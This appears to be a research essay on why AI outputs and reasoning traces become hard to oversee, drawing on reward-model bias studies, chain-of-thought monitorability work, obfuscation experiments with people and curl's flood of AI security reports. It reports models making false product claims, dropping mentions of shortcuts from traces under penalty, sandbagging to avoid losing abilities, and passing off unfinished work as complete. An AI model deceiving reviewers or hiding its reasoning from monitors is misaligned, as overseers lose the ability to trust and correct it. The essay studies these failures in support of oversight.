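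*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided one of these problems by giving the model the facts. An AI assistant in a virtual shop could see a table of product features, while customers saw only prices. Before training for immediate user satisfaction, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 11.8% of cases where the table showed that it did not. After training, this rose to 67.9%. When the table left the feature blank, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts more than it had lost track of them. The experiment did not measure how well people could spot the false claims, but these customers could not check them before buying.

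### Length and confidence

Length is the best-known feature that can win approval without making an answer better. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement from RLHF in chat models. Reward models had learned to favor longer answers from human comparisons. GPT-4 also favored longer answers when used as a judge, so replacing human graders with a model does not necessarily remove the preference.

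*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested whether five reward models could ignore length. It compared wrong solutions to school maths problems with correct ones, and then with padded versions of the same correct ones. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, which take about 43 seconds to read, and the padded ones averaged 477 words, which take two minutes. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the concise correct solution over the wrong one, but usually picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

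All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated outright to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer contained such a phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on these rewards encourages a model to leave out honest expressions of doubt, which can help a busy reader decide where to look.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using a reward penalty proportional to the length of each response. The responses became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the researchers trained it without the penalty. A reviewer would have had less to read, but more errors to find and fewer signs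 of doubt to help find them. The researchers also examined 30 published works on reducing such biases, none of which reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

### Newer models and AI graders

An AI grader can miss errors that a person would probably catch. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. It repeated its final answer excessively or added empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using known correct answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A small amount of reliable checking may therefore help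 a lot in keeping approval tied to correctness, at least on problems with known answers.

Nobody appears to have repeated Wen's experiment with human reviewers on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence, Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is much less formal and draws mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, hard-to-check tasks, he found that the models often skipped the difficult parts and then produced long lists of what they had done, with little or no mention of what they had skipped. Their outputs seemed to be improving faster in appearance than in substance. Some write-ups convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even after he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.

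The essay attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, which fits the argument from imperfect approval. But it is one person's account of unusually demanding use, and it can't separate the effects of grading from other causes, such as a penalty for long outputs. When he asked the models directly, they generally reported that they had not finished, so a reviewer can learn something by asking. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

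## Reasoning traces that people cannot follow

People can learn what a finished answer doesn't show by asking the model what it left out or by reading its reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new and fragile opportunity. It lasts only as long as models write down the steps that matter in words that someone can follow.

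The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A readable trace adds little to monitorability if the important steps are missing. A trace may also contain every step but be in a language that the reviewer doesn't speak.

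### Why the wording may drift

Language models first learn to predict text written mostly by people, so their reasoning traces start out close to ordinary language. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers software can check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that this training largely rewards correct final answers. A trace in private shorthand earns the same reward as one in clear sentences if both lead to the same answer.

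If shorthand makes no difference to accuracy, the formula that Shapira and colleagues proved for an idealised form of training implies no push towards it or away from it, and the wording can wander. If shorthand helps even slightly, it spreads. Suppose that half of a model's traces use shorthand and reach the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of trace by its accuracy, the share in shorthand rises from 50% to 52% after one round and to 87% after twenty. (The numbers are invented, and real training is messier.)

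Cost may add to the pressure, since a shorter trace takes less computing power to produce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end people's ability to read a model's reasoning. A change of design could remove that ability completely. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the example of *latent reasoning*, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of writing them in words.

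The model has to use its own trace and learned language mostly from people, which works against drift. But a trace can be useful to the model even if people can't follow it.

### Traces that are already hard to read

Arun Jose tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), using an AI judge to look for meaningless text. The reasoning models other than Anthropic's Claude sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave readable answers. The traces were less readable on harder questions.

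It is unclear how much the illegible passages help. When Jose made models rely on only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the illegible parts contributed to correct answers. But removing passages may also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with what they meant. And when models answered the same question several times, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. Until researchers settle this, investigators can't safely skip passages that look like nonsense.

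Bronson Schoen and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, described a milder problem in 2025. In its reasoning traces, OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in senses not found in a dictionary. This could mislead readers more than gibberish does, because they may assume a familiar word has its usual meaning and not realise that they have misunderstood it.

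Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted a cheap way for developers to notice if traces were getting worse. They wrote instructions for an AI grader that gives each trace two scores from 0 to 4:

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy to follow, and all in the user's language | Contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed | Several important steps are missing |
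| 0 | Gibberish, or in another language | Contains none of the necessary steps |

The paper also defines scores of 1 and 3. Legibility here is close to readability, because a trace can earn full marks for it even if its reasoning is confused or wrong. The legibility score is also independent of the coverage score. If the user had asked in English, a complete proof in Chinese would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A fluent paragraph that jumps to the answer could score 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage.

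The researchers tested the grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on good traces that they had deliberately made worse. For one chemistry problem, they replaced the explanations with increasingly flowery and then nonsensical language, or removed more and more of the working. They also used software to damage a larger set of traces, in some cases by imitating the odd style that Schoen and colleagues had found. Damaging the wording lowered legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of full marks, and removing steps lowered coverage scores. The grader then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle-solving tests.

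| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below half marks for legibility. When the grader took marks off, it was usually for repetition or a convoluted structure, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. In a few cases, GPT-OSS gave a final solution that did not appear in its trace.

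These scores are hard to reconcile with Jose's results, perhaps partly because Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to correct answers. They excluded the others because a model may write a confused trace when a question is too hard for it, and such a trace reveals more about its ability than its openness. This makes sense for comparing models, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which answers are correct, and most needs to follow the traces behind the wrong ones. If traces become less readable as questions get harder, leaving out wrong answers removes many of the least readable traces.

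The grader was also a powerful model, which may follow a tangled argument more easily than a person can. It did not penalise length, so a trace that would take an hour to read could still get full marks. Emmons and colleagues warn that the scores could overestimate how easy models are to monitor in practice. A sudden fall in the scores would be worth investigating, but a score of 99% doesn't mean that a person could check the reasoning.

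### Steps that never get written

Emmons and colleagues used hard problems because a model needs written steps to solve a hard enough problem, and a reader can learn something from those steps. A model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so its trace may be a justification it composed afterwards. For example, a model that has memorized the product of 17 and 24 can still write out a calculation it didn't use.

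Models have since become able to solve harder problems without writing out their working. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve this way. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes at most for the earlier models the institute had tested.

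This means that a reader can no longer assume GPT-6 Astra needed the steps it wrote down, even for a problem that would take a good student half an hour. It doesn't show that the model leaves steps out when it does write a trace, but even a complete, legible and correct trace might not describe how the model found the answer.

In May 2026, the institute drew on interviews with 25 experts to predict that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up in December with results from testing models before release. Many of the properties that make systems easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

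OpenAI reached a similar view a month earlier. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make traces less informative: solving problems without a trace, and controlling what the trace contains when instructed to. Models that predicted text better, and models with certain design changes, were better at reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

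The present is less gloomy than this forecast. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and neither OpenAI's two measures nor the institute's 40-minute figure involves a person trying to read a trace. But the forecast is troubling because developers want better text prediction anyway. If better prediction also lets models do more without writing, traces could become less informative even if nobody makes a mistake in training.

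### Can a weaker reader use the trace?

A grader can report that all the steps are present without using any of them, so Roytburg and colleagues gave the traces to readers that had to use the steps. Twelve openly available models each attempted 7,033 problems, producing 84,396 traces. The problems included 5,000 from mathematics competitions, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the admissions test for American law schools.

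The researchers then took problems that all the large models had solved, and cut off the traces at many points between the beginning and the end. They gave each partial trace to two weak models, one with 3.8 billion parameters and the other with 1 billion. The weak model had to carry on from there, with room for 1,024 tokens of its own, and give an answer. *Transfer utility* is its average accuracy over all the cut-off points:

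transfer utility = (1 / |X|) Σ μ(x)

X is the set of cut-off points, |X| is how many there are, and μ(x) is the share of problems that the weak models solve after reading the first x% of the trace. In an invented example with four cut-off points, one model explains its working as it goes and another mostly just announces the result:

| Share of the trace shown | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Transfer utility |
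|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working explained | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Result announced | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

A reader given the whole trace does slightly better with the second model because it can copy the result. The first model still scores higher because its steps are useful before the answer appears. A trace could score well just by giving the answer in its first line, so the researchers also measured how evenly the weak models' first correct answers were spread along the trace. When they recalculated transfer utility using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking of the twelve models stayed much the same.

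More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. Six of the twelve show how loose the pattern is:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

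The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for the helpfulness of its traces. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate and wrote the most helpful traces, so a capable model can write steps that a weaker one can follow. The published rankings of the twelve models by accuracy and by transfer utility correlate at only about −0.17. The safer reading is that accuracy does not make traces more helpful, rather than that it makes them less helpful.

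Longer traces had higher transfer utility. The correlation with length (0.68) was stronger than the correlation with accuracy, which was almost unchanged (−0.37) after controlling for length. OpenAI has also found that longer traces are easier to monitor.

The readers in this experiment were models, not people, and the difference probably matters most for long traces, because people get bored and models don't. Traces from OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens, or about 4,300 words, which take a person about 18 minutes to read. Those from Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens, which take about two minutes. There is little evidence from people, but in 2025 Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, and DeepSeek-R1's were rated the least interpretable. In Roytburg's experiment, that model's traces were among the most useful to weak models. Both results could be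 right, because the ratings measure how a trace reads, not how well people could use it.

Helping someone finish a solution is also different from helping them find a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested the second by asking weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were genuine failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and adjusted what followed to agree with it. The results depended on the subject:

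- **In mathematics**, the weak models judged traces better when they came from models with high transfer utility. They caught more of the wrong ones and raised fewer false alarms.
- **In the logic puzzles**, they raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more of the wrong traces. The false acceptance rate therefore did not improve.
- **In graduate-level science**, the benefit disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the traces.

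The researchers attribute the science result to the weak models' lack of the necessary facts. A reader can redo arithmetic from the page, but if a trace misstates the properties of an enzyme, only someone who knows the enzyme will notice. The same presumably applies to people, so a well-written trace helps reviewers least in the subjects they don't know well.

The study also found that, among correct answers, reward models' scores had almost no relation to transfer utility, so training on those scores would not particularly favor traces that others can use.

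### When a penalty reaches the trace

If training neglects the trace, the obvious remedy is to reward or penalise what the trace contains. A case at Google shows the danger. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that only works on the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

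| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the traces | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts that the trace did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number grew by the same 26%. It would then have mentioned about 89 of them at first and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted the admissions would think that cheating had fallen by a tenth, when it had in fact risen by a quarter. Someone who counted suspicious words would be even more reassured. (The 26% describes features of the solutions, which are only a rough guide to the number of shortcuts.)

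In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. The traces became less informative, but nothing in the figures suggests they became harder to read, so a readability test would probably not have detected the change.

Grading traces doesn't always do this much damage. OpenAI also graded some models' traces by accident, and its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence good enough to remove about 80% of the worry the accident would otherwise have caused. The effect probably depends on what the grader penalises and how strongly.

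A third case involves a penalty that discourages a model from moving too far from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. Developers often use this penalty, which has nothing to do with shortcuts. They measure the distance by relative entropy, the same quantity that Levy used for a reader's change of belief, and subtract it from the reward. This should help keep traces in ordinary language. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their traces described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The finding surprised the researchers, and it comes from experiments in which the models had plenty of opportunity to cheat.

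Developers therefore face a trade-off between readable and faithful traces. A trace may drift into wording that people can't follow if training puts no pressure on it, but such pressure may produce a fluent trace that no longer shows what the model is doing. The size of the trade-off is unknown, because none of these cases tested a reward for clear wording alone. Rewarding shorter sentences may do much less harm than penalizing traces that reveal misbehavior.

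For someone investigating an incident, a fluent but unfaithful trace is worse than one that is hard to read, because it gives them a false explanation and no reason to keep looking. One way to avoid this trade-off between readability and faithfulness is to leave the trace unchanged and have the model rewrite its solution in a separate, checkable form.

### Leaving the reading to models

People may not need to follow traces at all. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is already typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. A model reads much faster than a person and can be fluent in any language that a trace switches to. The monitor doesn't have to be the more capable model, since OpenAI has effectively used GPT-4o to monitor the more capable o3-mini. Emmons and colleagues treat readability for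 people as a lower bound on monitorability because an AI monitor may understand some traces that people cannot.

This reply is strong, since agents now produce so much text that there is no realistic alternative to having a monitor read it. But a monitor can't read steps that the trace leaves out. At the end of Google's training run, a monitor that read every trace perfectly but looked at nothing else would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts, because the traces did not mention them. To find those, the monitor has to look at the solutions too.

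Someone also has to decide whether to believe the monitor, which is much easier when it reports a problem. Suppose an agent writes a trace of 40,000 words, which would take a person nearly three hours to read. If the monitor reports that the agent skipped a test, it can quote the passage. Software can confirm that the quotation appears in the trace, and a person can compare it with the test logs in a few minutes. If the monitor reports no problems, there is no passage to check, so the person's confidence depends on how often the monitor misses problems.

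A person can estimate how well a monitor detects faults by giving it traces whose faults are already known, but the choice of faults can greatly affect the result. In Roytburg's mathematics test, the weak monitors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's traces when the errors were planted, but only 0.47 when the model had made the errors itself. (F1 combines the share of wrong traces that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, and a perfect score is 1.) The genuine errors came from harder problems, which explains some of the fall, and for DeepSeek-R1 the score dropped only from 0.90 to 0.85. But anyone who had tested the monitors on planted errors alone would have trusted them far too much with GPT-OSS-120B. Human experts still have to do some difficult reading to identify genuine errors for the test, though less than if they checked every trace themselves.

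## Difficulty used on purpose

Training can make a reasoning trace hard to follow without anyone intending it, but people sometimes write obscurely because they benefit from it. A bank that has to disclose a fee may prefer that customers not notice it, and fine print can satisfy the law as well as a clear sentence would. The bank gains only if customers fail to make the obvious inference that a hidden fee is probably large.

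### A game of secret numbers

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether people draw this conclusion. In their main sessions, 294 participants played 30 rounds in changing pairs, sometimes as the sender and sometimes as the receiver. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers, up to 20, the report to the receiver would contain. A computer then picked that many whole numbers that added up to the secret number, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

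Senders could not lie, but they could make the truth tedious to work out. If the secret number was 2, the shortest report was simply "2", and one of the longest might be:

4, −7, 9, 2, −10, 6, −1, 8, −5, 3, −9, 10, −2, −6, 7, 1, −8, 5, −3, −2

In theory, senders should not be able to hide a bad number in a long report. Suppose every sender chose a long report and receivers couldn't add up the numbers in it. Receivers would guess the average secret number, 5.5, so senders with a 6 or more would do better with a short report. Long reports would then come only from senders with 1 to 5, and receivers would lower their guess to 3. Senders with a 4 or 5 would now switch too, then those with a 3, and finally those with a 2. Economists call this *unraveling*. Only senders with a 1 would still have no reason to switch, so receivers could infer the worst number from a long report as surely as they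 could read it in a short one.

The participants behaved differently. More than 72% of senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 chose a report of at least 15 numbers, and most of them chose all 20. More than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 chose five numbers or fewer. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1, and 0.9 too high when it was 2. By the researchers' measure, a sender with a 2 could expect to earn about 71% more than if receivers had never been misled. Even so, senders with a 3 or less sent a short report 16% of the time, perhaps out of fairness.

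Most receivers knew that long reports tended to mean low secret numbers. After the game, participants estimated the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their average estimate was 2.5, lower than the true average of 3.6, and only 12.6% of them guessed too high. But of the 160 who also took a short test of adding up 20 numbers, about a third overestimated how many answers they had got right. A receiver who hurries through a long report and gets 7 should suspect a mistake in the sum, because senders with a 7 rarely choose long reports, but an overconfident receiver will answer 7 anyway.

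Jin and colleagues compared receivers' average errors on long reports with the predictions of several models. A positive error means the receiver guessed too high.

| | Low secret numbers | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model without bias | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model with some naive receivers | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model with overconfident receivers | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

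Even the model without bias predicts guesses that are too high for low numbers, partly because nobody can guess below 1. Only the model with overconfidence also matches the guesses for middle and high numbers.

Participants saw the true number after every round, and receivers made smaller mistakes with practice but still guessed too high. Senders with a 1 learned to send longer reports. Telling people how often each answer occurs may not help much. In a later test, 70 participants were told this before adding up similar lists. When the correct answer was 1, their totals were 0.95 too high on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group was too small to rule out a real improvement.

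Warning reviewers to distrust obscure outputs may therefore do little good if they still trust their own interpretation of those outputs. Jin and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence also affects people who read difficult language. The receivers in their study also had to answer within a minute and could not ask for a shorter report, as reviewers often can.

### Company reports

Public companies in the United States have to publish an annual report on their finances and risks. The average report grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, which takes almost three hours to read at 238 words per minute.

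Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured the difficulty of these reports by their length and by the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Li found that companies with lower earnings had longer annual reports with higher Fog scores. A Fog score is meant to be the number of years of education a reader needs, and a report with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18. According to the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, Li used more than 55,000 annual reports and found that a company's reports also became harder to read when its earnings fell. Profits lasted better at companies whose reports were easier to read. Li suggested that managers might be using difficulty to hide bad news from investors.

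Robert Bloomfield, an accounting researcher, explained in 2002 why even professional investors might not see through this. Extracting information from a public document takes time and money, so share prices reflect facts that are hard to find less fully than those that are easy to find. Managers who must disclose bad news can therefore still benefit from making it hard to find.

But bad news may simply take more explaining. A company with steady profits can report them in a sentence, while one that lost money on a merger has to describe the merger, any lawsuits and its plans for recovery. Bloomfield (2008) weighed several explanations for Li's results in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*.

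The Fog index is also a poor measure of business writing. It counts "company" and "management" as difficult words because they have three or more syllables. Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, concluded that one of the index's two components is wrong for financial documents and the other is difficult to measure. They found that a document's file size was a better guide to readability. But a file may be large because the company padded its report or because it had more to report.

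Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, offer another innocent explanation for the link between readability and profit. They found that the prevalence of numbers in managers' discussion of results largely accounts for it. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of such studies, notes that it is hard in these studies to separate difficult language from other kinds of complexity.

Li's results are therefore weak evidence that managers conceal things on purpose. The secret-number game is much better evidence of intent, because a 1 is no harder to report than a 10. Senders with low numbers had no reason to choose long reports except to mislead the receiver or make the receiver's task harder.

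### Convoluted writing with nothing to hide

People also write convoluted sentences when they have nothing to conceal. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, a follow-up to their work on contracts, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked why laws contain so many centre-embedded clauses. They had 200 people with no particular legal training write laws against crimes such as arson and bribery, and stories about someone committing those crimes. Participants put a centre-embedded clause in 48% of the sentences in their laws and 6% of those in their stories.

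Stories are very different from laws, so a second experiment used a closer comparison. Eighty people wrote laws and described laws as a tour guide might explain them to foreign visitors. The shares were 55% for the laws and 26% for the descriptions, although both had to state the crime and its punishment.

The researchers also tested whether such clauses build up through editing, as lawyers add conditions to existing sentences. In the first experiment, participants did half of the writing tasks by drafting a text and then adding further details, and the other half with all the details from the start. They used centre-embedding at about the same rate either way. Martínez and colleagues think that people use unusual language to signal that a law has official force, much as rhyme marks a magic spell. Participants may also simply have imitated the laws they had seen. The experiments don't separate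 these explanations, but neither involves writers hiding bad news.

Convoluted writing is stronger evidence of concealment when honest people rarely write that way. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 documents hide something, and that 80 of those 100 are convoluted. If half of the 900 honest documents are also convoluted, a convoluted document has a 15% chance of hiding something (80 out of 530). If 5% of the honest documents are convoluted, the chance is 64% (80 out of 125).

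Difficult writing by honest people also protects those who want to conceal something. Receivers in the secret-number game knew that the sender had chosen the length of every report, so they could hold a long one against the sender. Readers of contracts and annual reports usually can't tell whether the writer chose to make the text difficult, which makes unraveling less likely.

### What an AI system would need

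An AI system could use difficulty in the same way, by making an output hard to read so that reviewers miss something they would otherwise correct. It would need a reason to avoid correction, some idea of what readers miss and the skill to exploit it. It would also need to avoid being penalized for writing hard-to-read output.

There is some evidence that models may act to avoid correction. In a 2024 test by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. But the researchers had set up this situation and made sure the model read about it, and the model gave wrong answers rather than obscure ones. Nobody appears to have shown that a model writes less clearly when it expects a reviewer to correct it.

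It is less clear whether models can predict what readers miss. Estimates based on an ordinary language model's word probabilities fall far short of how much garden path sentences slow people down. Yoshida and colleagues closed most of that gap by training a model on people's reading times, so a model can learn something about human difficulty from the right data. But reading times don't measure which errors people miss, and the faulty `i != j` assertion probably fooled programmers because it looked so ordinary. A direct test would have a model predict which errors reviewers will miss, then compare its predictions with the errors they do miss. The assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used would suit this test because programmers caught some of the errors far more often than others.

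Developers can train a model to mislead its checkers. Kirchner and colleagues did this by rewarding a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that a checker accepted. Their experiment does not show that a model would mislead checkers without being rewarded for it.

Nobody asked the models that Wen and colleagues studied to mislead anyone, so their behavior is closer to being unprompted. Reviewers accepted more of the models' wrong answers after training, but this could happen without any intention on the models' part. It is also better evidence of persuasion than of obscurity, since only the programs became harder to read. Redwood Research described another example of persuasion, in which write-ups convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete.

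Whether a model is penalized for difficult writing depends on the output. Some developers reward readable final answers, but training mostly doesn't score the wording of reasoning traces, so a trace can become obscure without penalty. Reviewers can also penalize difficulty by refusing work they can't follow, but this is hard when they need the work, and how often they do it with AI outputs is unknown.

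Hard problems lead to more mistakes and also to less readable text, as Jose found with reasoning traces. A model's wrong outputs could therefore be harder to read than its correct ones even if the model was not hiding its errors. The same confound affects the research on company reports. Researchers could control for it by giving a model the same problems twice, once when it expects a reviewer to correct its errors and once when it does not. If expecting correction made its wrong outputs harder to read but not its correct ones, that would be much stronger evidence that it was hiding its errors on purpose.

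### More reports than people can check

Reviewers can also struggle when each output is clear enough but there are too many to review. This happened to the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has about 30 billion installations, in devices from phones to cars. The maintainers have to investigate every report of a possible security flaw.

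At first, the main problem was false reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl received about two reports a week. About 20% were worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he tried requiring people to declare AI use, banning offenders and shaming them publicly. None of this worked well enough, and the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026.

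The reports then became much more accurate, but the workload grew. By April, the share that described real vulnerabilities had risen to about 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as in two months two years earlier (Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for several days in a row. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared, but every report was now hundreds of lines long, with convoluted and often repetitive explanations.

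Accurate reports take longer to assess than bad ones. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that assessing each issue takes hours to days. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would require 20 hours of work. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick by comparison.

In November, a scanning service from Anthropic that curl had joined sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

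| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the maintainers still had to check the other four carefully. One of these was completely wrong. It had the issue backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A reviewer who had come to trust the reports after reading dozens of sound ones could easily have accepted it. Stenberg also found the reports too long, even for simple issues.

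Writing these reports costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The half-hour is an assumption, and the company sells security products, but even at five minutes per finding, the review would cost far more than the scan.

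This could have happened without anyone intending to overwhelm curl. The maintainers can't reject reports just for being too long, because a real vulnerability is dangerous even when it is badly described. curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that he suspected some contributors pasted in AI explanations because they didn't understand the changes themselves.

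Since 26 October, curl has also handled reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes more people will share the work.

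## Training models to write for a weaker checker

The maintainers of curl can only ask people to send shorter, clearer reports, but a developer who trains a model can reward it for outputs that are easy to check. Having a person review every output would be slow and expensive, so some researchers use a small language model instead. They train a large model to write solutions that the small one can judge, and hope that people will find those solutions easier to judge too.

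### Provers and verifiers

The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier can't answer the question alone and has no reason to trust the prover, but may still be able to check what the prover sends. For example, the question might be whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by hand takes a while, but a verifier who receives 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. If the question is about 8,053, which is prime, the prover can't send any pair that passes this check.

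A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". A verifier that multiplies the two numbers has both properties.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this arrangement into a game for training neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when that is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when "yes" is the right answer and compete when it isn't.

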